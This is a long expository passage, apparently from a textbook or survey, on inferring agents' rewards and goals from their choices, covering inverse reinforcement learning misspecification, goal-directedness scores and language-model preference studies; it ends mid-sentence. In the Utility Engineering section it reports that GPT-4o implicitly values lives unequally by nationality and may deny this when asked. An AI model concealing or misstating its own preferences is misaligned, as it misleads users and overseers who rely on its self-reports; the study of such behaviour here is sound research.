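Some mistakes about the agent do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which ones for the three most common models of sequential behaviour. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent follows the logit rule, but evaluates each action as if it would behave perfectly afterwards. A *maximum-causal-entropy* agent follows the soft Bellman equations, which take its later randomness into account. An *optimal* agent always takes a best action.

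Skalse and Abate use two standards of success. The weaker requires the inferred rewards to have the same best policies as the true ones, and the stronger also requires them to rank all other policies correctly. The table gives the kinds of behaviour for which each model meets these standards, assuming the observer has unlimited data and knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

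| Observer's model | Right best policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The agent is Boltzmann-rational, at any temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The agent fits the model, at any temperature |
| Optimal | The agent takes all the optimal actions and no others | Never |

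Assuming the wrong temperature is harmless by these standards because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. An observer could also mistake an epsilon-greedy agent for a Boltzmann-rational one and still learn which policies are best. But the inferred sizes of the rewards would be wrong, and the ranking of the suboptimal policies might be wrong too.

Mistakes about the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose the animal heads for West 60 per cent of the time from either site, with τ = 1 and a true discount factor of 0.9. As before, any value function V gives rewards that fit this behaviour. With V set to −1,000 at East and 0 at West, we can compare an observer who knows the discount factor with one who thinks it is 0.91.

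| Assumed discount factor | Reward for moving to East | Reward per step for staying there | True total from going East and staying | True total from staying at West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 899.1 | −100.9 | −9 | −5 |
| 0.91 | 909.1 | −90.9 | 91 | −5 |

The totals use the animal's true discount factor. In the upper row, the rewards almost cancel, correctly leaving a small advantage for West. In the lower row, they do not cancel, so the observer wrongly concludes that going to East would be much better for the animal.

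Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure such errors on a scale from 0, when the true and inferred rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about either the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce an error of 0.5, which they regard as very large. Both results apply to all three models above.

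They also show that none of the usual smooth models can guarantee a small error when the observed frequencies are slightly off. An agent that chooses A 50.1 per cent of the time and one that chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but under the logit rule they have opposite preferences.

These are worst cases. The error in the table depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel, and an observer who always picked the smallest rewards that fit would avoid it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might rule out many such examples, provided the true rewards aren't excluded. Their error measure also ignores the size of the rewards, so if an agent is nearly indifferent, reversing its tiny preference counts as a complete failure.

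### How sensitive are inferred rewards in practice?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too find that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. But constructing that case requires changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

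They then assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Let π be the person's true policy, π̃ the observer's model of it, and θ̃ the observer's estimate. Then

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;E_s\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

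where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits, and c measures the strength of the concavity. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

The assumption can fail in ordinary problems. The choice between 4 for certain and the gamble violates it if the noise is in utility and the unknown parameter is r, because as r increases, the gamble is less likely to be chosen until r reaches 0.41, and then more likely.

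Hong and colleagues tested their result in small grid worlds where the observer had to infer how much an agent valued reaching a goal. Some of the simulated agents underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and others were too short-sighted. Another test used the computer game Lunar Lander, in which the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land. Ten people played a simplified version and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and mixed it, in growing proportions, into a model of near-perfect play. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the mixture came closer to the real players. A small error in the model did not cause a large error in the estimate in any of the tests.

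Skalse and Abate object that squared distance is a poor measure of error for reward functions. Doubling every reward leaves an ordinary agent's preferences unchanged but can produce a huge distance, while two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close together. This objection has less force in Hong and colleagues' tests, where the only unknown was one meaningful number. But for the same reason, the tests provide little evidence about cases where the whole reward function is unknown, which is when rewards that nearly cancel can cause problems.

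Larger mistakes about the agent do cause serious errors. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared an observer who knew the agent's bias with one who always assumed Boltzmann choice, using randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Assuming the wrong model made the observer's inferences far worse than any of the biases did when the observer knew about them. In one example, an agent that sees at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a distant one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper also found that an observer who knows the bias can sometimes learn more from an irrational agent than from a perfectly rational one.

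The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Someone who orders B because A has sold out may seem to prefer B to A. Skalse and Abate cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) as showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

Assuming the wrong model is risky, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't also infer the model from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy and looks for pairs that would produce it.

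Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner might produce the same policy whatever the rewards were. Three very different pairs produce the 60/30/10 split, for example:

| Planner | Utilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Logit rule with τ = 1 | 1.79, 1.10, 0 |
| Logit rule with τ = −1, which favours worse actions | −1.79, −1.10, 0 |
| Choose 60/30/10 regardless of utility | Any |

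When the observer knows the planner, watching the person in other environments can resolve many of the remaining ambiguities. But it can't show which of these planners is correct, because each can be extended to match the person's behaviour everywhere. Anyone who tries to help the person therefore runs a serious risk. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

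When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any program that outputs a pair fitting the behaviour can be made to output the behaviour itself by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. Another short instruction turns the behaviour into a trivial pair, such as a planner that always produces this behaviour and a reward function that is always zero. Trivial pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

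Simplicity doesn't help determine the sign of the rewards either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the middle row of the table, adds only a few symbols, so the true preferences and their opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is much more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. They think this requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain, partly because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

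Armstrong and Mindermann say that this last step is a conjecture, and whether it holds affects how bad the problem is. If the true pair contained only what is needed to generate the behaviour, it could be as simple as the trivial pairs, and the shortest program for a trivial pair might even contain the true one. The result also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language that gives the true pair a very short name. The argument about reversed preferences doesn't need the conjecture, but it also assumes a language that can easily express a change of sign.

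### Adding assumptions or other data

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for the smallest set that would make it possible to infer preferences.

Even a weak assumption can rule out some of the absurd pairs. For example, the reversed preferences no longer fit if the observer assumes a logit rule with a positive temperature. Researchers who want to allow for systematic mistakes usually assume a particular family of mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several examples, including work by Evans and colleagues on people who give too much weight to the near future and by Singh and colleagues on people who are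 sensitive to risk. Such methods can separate a bias from a preference only if the person's real biases belong to the assumed family.

A program could instead learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the behavioural model and the rewards in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties. Hong and colleagues take the lesson to be that it is hard to learn general biases without prior knowledge, even from behaviour in many similar tasks.

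Another option is to study the person first in tasks where the observer already knows the rewards. If the person cares only about money in those tasks, their choices between known sums reveal their temperature, which the observer can then use to interpret choices between things of unknown value. This works only if the person is equally careful in both settings. Someone who concentrates harder when money is at stake will seem more careful than they usually are, and the observer will underestimate how much they care about everything else.

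## How much evidence of a goal does a distribution of actions give?

An observer who estimates a person's temperature from choices between sums of money assumes that the person wants something. With a die, a thermostat or a trained program, the observer first has to decide whether to attribute a goal at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this standard into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a goal than by supposing that it acts uniformly at random.

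### From a causal model to a score

The calculation starts from a causal model, which lists variables and shows which affect which. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The variables are the cheese's position, the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese.

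The observer chooses one variable to treat as a decision, here the move, and a utility function to test, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. What behaviour does this utility function predict? A real agent may pursue its goal badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that the mouse could reach. For each level they take the policy that reaches it with the highest entropy (causal entropy, if there are several decisions). Such a policy pursues the goal to a certain degree and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these are the logit policies p_β, where β is 1/τ and can take any value, including negative ones. The observer then finds the β that best predicts the actual policy π and compares it with uniform choice over the k actions:

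$$G=\max_\beta\;E_\pi\bigl[\ln p_\beta(a\mid s)\bigr]+\ln k$$

With several decisions, the score adds up the gains from each.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β is ln 2, which makes the logit policy move towards the cheese equally often. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 under a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19.

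| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each move by the 80 per cent mouse adds 0.19 to the score on average, so after 24 moves the logit policy would typically make the observed behaviour about 100 times as probable as coin tosses would. A mouse that always goes to the cheese reaches that ratio within seven moves. Bigger problems allow higher scores because the agent has more opportunities to show what it is doing.

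### Rescaled utilities and avoidance

Adding a constant to the utilities, or multiplying them by a constant, doesn't change the score. Multiplying would change it if the observer kept the temperature fixed at 1. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with 2 and −2, so the same mouse would seem more goal-directed in the second case. Searching over β removes the problem, because doubling the utilities halves the best β.

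At the best β, the logit policy has the same expected utility as the agent. For a known utility function, the agent's behaviour therefore affects the score only through its expected utility. Suppose actions A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. An agent that always takes B is perfectly predictable, but its expected utility is the same as that of uniform choice, so its score for this utility function is 0.

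The constant can also be negative, which is why a mouse that avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than uniform choice.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a signed measure, which is 1 if an agent makes full use of its abilities, 0 if it does no better than chance and negative if it does worse. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore be fully goal-directed even if it doesn't build the tallest tower. Action frequencies alone can't separate ability from effort. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents moved more randomly and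 departed further from the optimal policy in grids that were larger and had more obstacles. They may have pursued the goal just as much but found it harder to reach.

### When many policies do equally well

Suppose the mouse can move in four directions and always goes north. If only north leads to cheese, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. If east leads to cheese too, the highest-entropy policy that always gets the cheese splits evenly between north and east. It gives each of the mouse's moves north a probability of one half, so the score falls to 0.69. If every direction leads to cheese, the score is 0.

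In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that an optimal agent gets the maximum score only if its policy is the unique optimum, and doubted that scores would change smoothly for nearly optimal agents. A co-author replied that it is reasonable for the score to depend on uniqueness, because an agent that follows one of many optimal policies is more likely to be doing so by accident. The co-author added that if utility is constant, every policy is optimal and none should get the maximum score.

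The co-author also recalled, without giving a proof, that the score rises with the agent's utility when the agent does better than uniform choice and falls with it when the agent does worse. For a single menu, this follows from the formula. If the agent earns an average utility of ū, its score is the maximum over β of

$$\beta\bar u-\ln\sum_a\exp(\beta u(a))+\ln k$$

A small increase in ū raises the score by β times the increase, and the best β is positive exactly when the agent does better than uniform choice. The reply answers the objection if the score measures evidence. But then the score can't also measure how much the agent wants something, because two equally determined mice will score differently if one has more routes to the cheese.

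MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time, first for the true reward function and then for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
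|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence for the true reward, though the slight rise at four squares doesn't fit this explanation. The scores in the right-hand column stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that values only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. The search for that function used a neural network and can miss the best answer. It seems to have done so with one goal square, where the true reward scores higher.

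In another test, the agent followed an epsilon-greedy policy. When it acted at random on 10 per cent of steps, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At 50 per cent, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9. The first two scores may differ so much because random steps near a cliff risk a large loss of reward, so a much more random agent that stayed away from the cliff could do as well.

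### Which variables and which utility functions?

If the observer allows utility functions over the actions themselves, the score gives no evidence about goals. For any frequencies from a single menu, there is a utility function that fits them, so the score is then ln k minus the entropy. For a 60/30/10 split, that is 0.20. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend testing utility functions over outcomes, not actions. They say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

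Even if we consider outcomes, a habit can look like a goal. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for getting cheese if the cheese is on the left half the time. If the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time, the same mouse scores 0.37, nearly twice as much as the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Moving the cheese more often would expose the habit. Kenton and colleagues had earlier built this test into their definition of an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when its environment starts to work differently. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score describes behaviour only in the circumstances the observer has seen, and suggest that changing how the environment works might separate true goals from spurious ones.

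Comparing an agent's actions only with uniform random choice also leaves out other explanations that don't involve goals. Orseau and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by calculating the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device".

The score is always 0 for an outcome the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that if the grid contains no cheese, every behaviour gets the highest available score, 0, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is harmless if 0 means "no evidence", and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't show the lack of a goal. But the score can therefore miss obvious goals, such as a penalty taker's wish to beat a goalkeeper who dives each way half the time.

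Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and all three goals could predict the same moves. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because such a measure describes only how well a model fits a system. Dennett already accepts much of this in his standard. An observer could still rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal, for instance by feeding the mouse first or offering it a different cheese.

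The score doesn't distinguish ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as highly for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. For example, an agent that seems to care about next week will seem to care at least as much about tomorrow, because it can affect next week only through tomorrow.

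### Agents that only want variety

Could an agent pursue food and safety without valuing either? Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, describe agents that do. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. It maximises

$$E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\kappa\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

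where the first entropy is that of its action, the second is that of the next state once it has acted, and α and κ are their weights. The solution is the soft Bellman policy with temperature α and a reward of κH(S′|s, a). If κ is zero, so is the reward.

An agent with zero reward would choose uniformly if every state offered the same number of actions. But a dead agent has only one "action", staying dead. Suppose an animal with zero reward must choose between a path to food and a path to starvation, and that if it reaches the food it will have two actions available at every later step. Let κ be zero and γ be 0.9. The value of life after the food is α ln 2/(1 − 0.9) and the value of death is zero, so the odds in favour of food are 2⁹ to 1. The animal chooses food 99.8 per cent of the time, which scores 0.68 out of a possible 0.69 for the goal of staying alive.

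Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a variety-seeking agent in four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. When its energy was low, it went to the food with little or no variation. Otherwise it roamed all four rooms. They also simulated a reward-seeking agent, which earned a reward for staying alive and a tiny one for reaching food. They had it choose at random on 45 per cent of steps so that the two agents survived equally well. The reward-seeking agent spent most of its time near one food source. In another simulation, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food. The variety-seeking mouse circled in both directions about equally often, while the reward-seeking mouse went clockwise on up to 90 per cent of its circuits.

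### Entropy alone or reward plus entropy?

These comparisons show that variety-seeking agents differ from epsilon-greedy ones, but an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus also varies its actions more when less is at stake. The variety-seeking agent with κ = 0 is such an agent with a reward of zero. Whether the reward is zero also depends on how we write the objective. If a state offers n actions, the entropy of the agent's choice is ln n minus its divergence from uniform choice. We could therefore describe the same agent as receiving a reward of α ln n in each state, minus a penalty for departing from uniform choice. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that if only the penalty remains, the agent moves at random.

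Observing one policy can't establish that an agent has a goal, because some reward function fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability. The hypothesis of zero reward is much easier to refute. If κ is zero, the policy doesn't depend on α, so an observer who knows the environment and the discount factor can predict the frequency of every action without fitting any parameters.

The two kinds of agent also respond differently to new situations. We could offer the animal a choice between death and a safe cell with plenty of food where only one action is available. If it values only the entropy of its actions, both options have zero value, and it chooses each half the time. If it also earns a reward of 0.1 for every step it is alive, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, it chooses the cell 71 per cent of the time. We could also make food unnecessary for survival. An animal that enjoys eating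 would still have a reason to visit the food, while one that values only entropy would have no special reason to.

When κ isn't zero, a noisy action can help test whether an agent's taste for variety is curiosity about facts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent with two actions, each of which ends the task. READ reveals an unknown fact about the world, and NOISE leads to one of two states at random. If α and κ are both 1, the agent chooses NOISE two-thirds of the time, so its taste for variety isn't curiosity about facts. If κ were 0, it would choose each action equally often, and if κ were −1, it would choose READ two-thirds of the time. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) notes that a negative weight on next-state entropy approximates *empowerment*, a drive to have many actions with predictable effects.

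An agent that values unpredictable outcomes and one that earns a fixed reward of 0.69 for choosing NOISE would both choose it 67 per cent of the time. We could tell them apart by letting NOISE lead to four states instead of two. The first agent would then choose NOISE 80 per cent of the time, while the second would still choose it 67 per cent of the time.

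## What do a language model's sampled answers reveal about preferences?

Developers train many language models with an explicit penalty for departing from a reference distribution, so an observer doesn't have to guess, as with an animal, whether the behaviour reflects a taste for variety or a tendency to stay close to some default.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit rule turns these numbers into probabilities, and a program samples the next token from them, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The probabilities of the possible answers are the model's action distribution. Anyone who can run the model and read its logits can calculate these probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from frequencies.

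### The reward implied by training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x comes from people's comparisons. Developers start with a model that imitates good answers, which serves as the reference, and train it to maximise its expected reward minus β times its divergence from the reference. This is the objective of an agent that departs from a default, with β as the temperature, so the best policy is

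$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The constant c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when people compare two of them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore did not need a separate reward function. Their method adjusts the language model directly until its log ratios predict the comparisons.

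Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | −0.18 |
| B | 10% | 25% | 0.92 |

The trained model gives A three times as often as B, even though B's implied reward is 1.10 higher, because the reference model gave A so much more often. If the people who made the comparisons followed the logit rule and training reached the optimum, they chose B over A 75 per cent of the time. An observer who saw only the trained model's answers would infer that they preferred A. With the same rewards and a β of 0.1, the model would give B more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

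Because c(x) is unknown, we can't use the log ratios to tell whether the model's answers to one prompt have higher reward than its answers to another. The reward also describes the preferences of the people who compared the answers, or some pooled version of those preferences, so concluding that the model itself wants B requires a further inference.

That step needs separate evidence, because every model has an implied reward, even one trained only to imitate a particular novelist. The log ratios can also be a poor guide to new cases. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares them with reward functions that have the same training data and nearly the same design but compute the reward from the model's internal state. The log ratios generalised worse, which the paper attributes mainly to their heavier reliance on superficial features of the wording.

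### The temperature set at use

The β in training is different from the *sampling temperature* T, which a user can change every time the model runs. The program divides each logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities. The model stays exactly the same, but its answers become more varied if T is above 1 and less varied if it is below 1. If A and B are single tokens and the only possible answers, the two models in the example give A with these frequencies:

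| Sampling temperature | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 63% |

The trained model at T = 0.5 behaves like the reference model at T = 1, so an observer who compared their answers at those temperatures would conclude that training had changed nothing. If the observer samples both models at T = 0.5, the gap between the log ratios is 2.20, twice its true size, and multiplying by T corrects it. At T = 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so the answers reveal as little as a greedy agent's choices.

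With longer answers, the temperature can change which answer is most common. Suppose that at T = 1 a model starts with X 60 per cent of the time and with Y 40 per cent. After X it splits evenly between two endings, and after Y there is only one. The answer that starts with Y is then the most common, at 40 per cent against 30 for each of the others. At T = 0.5, the model starts with X 69 per cent of the time, so the Y answer falls to 31 per cent and the other two rise to 35 per cent each.

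### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Researchers can also ask a model directly what it prefers, as Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did with 18 open and 5 proprietary models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times at a sampling temperature of 1, and they presented each pair in both orders.

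To turn the answers into utilities, the researchers used the same normal random utility model as Siththaranjan and colleagues, which gives each outcome's utility a mean and a spread. With 500 outcomes there are nearly 125,000 pairs, so they compared only a sample, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

Larger models gave more consistent answers by several measures. They chose between options more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the direction of each preference were random. These results are good evidence that a ranking describes the answers, but weaker evidence about the sizes of the gaps between utilities, because the accuracy test checked only which option of each pair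 a model chose more often.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities behave like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, where the utility of a lottery equals the expected utility of its outcomes. The match was closer in larger models. They then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so utilities fitted to forced choices also predict some answers to open questions.

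The best-known results are "exchange rates" between lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

They report that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it may deny this preference when asked outright. The rate depends heavily on a, which measures how much the number of lives matters. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is the exponential of the gap in b divided by a. A rate of 10 could come from a gap of 2.3 with a = 1, or a gap of only 0.23 with a = 0.1. If a model's answers depend little on the number of lives, a slight leaning on nationality can therefore look like an extreme view.

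The utilities may belong to the character a model is playing rather than to the model itself. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as a named politician, the utilities changed with the name. Those for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Even without a name, the model might be answering as a character, one that the developers' training made the default. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models do more than repeat opinions from their training data, because the utilities are consistent overall and can be predicted from the models' internal activity. But a model that imitated a consistent person well could also have utilities with both of these properties.

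### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much models' stated values depend on how researchers ask. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the response options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose people had answered the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

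They found similar effects in a simulated hiring task, where models compared or rated cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. So did calling the model a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager. Changing the number of points on the rating scale affected five of the six.

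Khan and colleagues ran these tests at a sampling temperature of 0, so the shifts come from the format and not from chance. That setting can also exaggerate the shifts. If a new format moves an option's probability only from 51 to 49 per cent, the answer at temperature 0 switches completely.

Khan and colleagues then returned to lives in different countries, using GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, as Mazeika and colleagues had. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries. They conclude that such answers result largely from how the question is asked. They measured preferences by average ratings instead of exchange rates, so they reproduced the unequal treatment but not the ten-to-one figure.

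The neutral answers are consistent with a model that is indifferent and was only breaking ties when forced to choose. They are also consistent with a model that has a leaning but was trained to say that all lives are equal. Adding lives to one side would help separate these explanations, since a tie-break should disappear once one option is clearly better. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the numbers, but their estimate of a ten-to-one rate relies on the fitted curves. If the true rate were that high, tie-breaking could not explain it. A more direct test would offer one Japanese life against five American lives, with a neutral option available.

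*Utility Engineering* answers part of the general criticism with robustness checks. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the question. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it remained strongly correlated across these changes. Correlations between utilities fitted at different sampling temperatures were above 0.99, though a correlation would not reveal a change in the scale of the gaps between utilities. All these checks kept the forced choice, so they don't address the effect of a neutral option.

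The two groups also interpret order effects differently. Khan and colleagues treat sensitivity to format as a sign that a preference is unstable. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". They argue that the models express indifference this way when they have to choose. Averaging the choices across both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted other choices much better.

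However, averaging over the two orders can make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model chooses x 90 per cent of the time when x comes first and 20 per cent when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, which the logit formula turns into a utility gap of 0.20. If the model adds a fixed bonus to the utility of whichever option comes first, the two frequencies imply a bonus of 1.79 and a gap of 0.41, about twice the first estimate. An observer who wants to know the size of the gap should therefore fit the order effect instead of averaging over it.

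Both studies used models several generations older than those of late 2026. Consistency rose with scale in *Utility Engineering*, so the figures from both studies may be a poor guide to current systems.

### Can we read a reward from the logits?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a bolder claim, which is that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function. They treat writing as a sequential decision problem in which the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. Since a language model's logits determine its probabilities just as Q-values do in the soft Bellman equations, Li and colleagues use the logits as Q-values and solve for the reward:

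$$\hat r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$$

where s′ is the text with the new token added, α is the temperature and V is the smoothed maximum of the logits.

As with the animal at its two feeding sites, any other V would fit the same behaviour. For example, adding 5 to every logit at one step leaves the probabilities unchanged, but with α = 1 it raises the reward for the token chosen at that step by 5 and lowers the reward for the previous token by 5. Li and colleagues accept that even full knowledge of the policy can't reveal the true reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the reward becomes unique if we take the smallest one that fits, but choosing the smallest is only a convention.

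Li and colleagues concentrate instead on comparing whole answers to the same prompt. When we add up the rewards along an answer, the V terms cancel except at the start, and the total is

$$\hat r(\text{answer})=\alpha\ln\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})+V(\text{prompt})$$

The more likely answer therefore always has the higher reward. For the trained model in the two-answer example, this formula with α = 1 gives A a reward 1.10 higher than B's, while Rafailov and colleagues' formula with β = 1 gives B the higher reward by the same amount. The formulas give different results because this one compares the model with a uniform distribution over tokens, while theirs compares it with a reference model. The model's answers alone cannot show which baseline is right. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which makes a parallel claim about models fine-tuned on example answers, also measures rewards relative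 to a chosen baseline.

If the reward is just the log probability, it favours whatever people write most often, which can be a problem. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a language model should be able to describe a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not present it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

Li and colleagues prove that their reward predicts comparisons well if the people who wrote the training text chose each token as if to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. If the model's log probability for each token is within ε of the writers', the error in any predicted comparison between answers of H tokens is at most αHε/2. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.5 for answers of 100 tokens. At 200 tokens it reaches 1 and no longer rules out any error.

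In their experiments, the extracted reward did better than asking a language model to act as a judge, and sometimes better than reward functions trained on human comparisons. This may be due more to the model's knowledge than to any preferences it has. One special case of their method asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward, but a model can be good at recognising correct answers without preferring them.

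### Training on preferences that form a cycle

All these methods assign each answer a single number. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop that assumption. They train a program to predict how often people prefer one answer to another, without requiring the predictions to fit any ranking. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest competitor:

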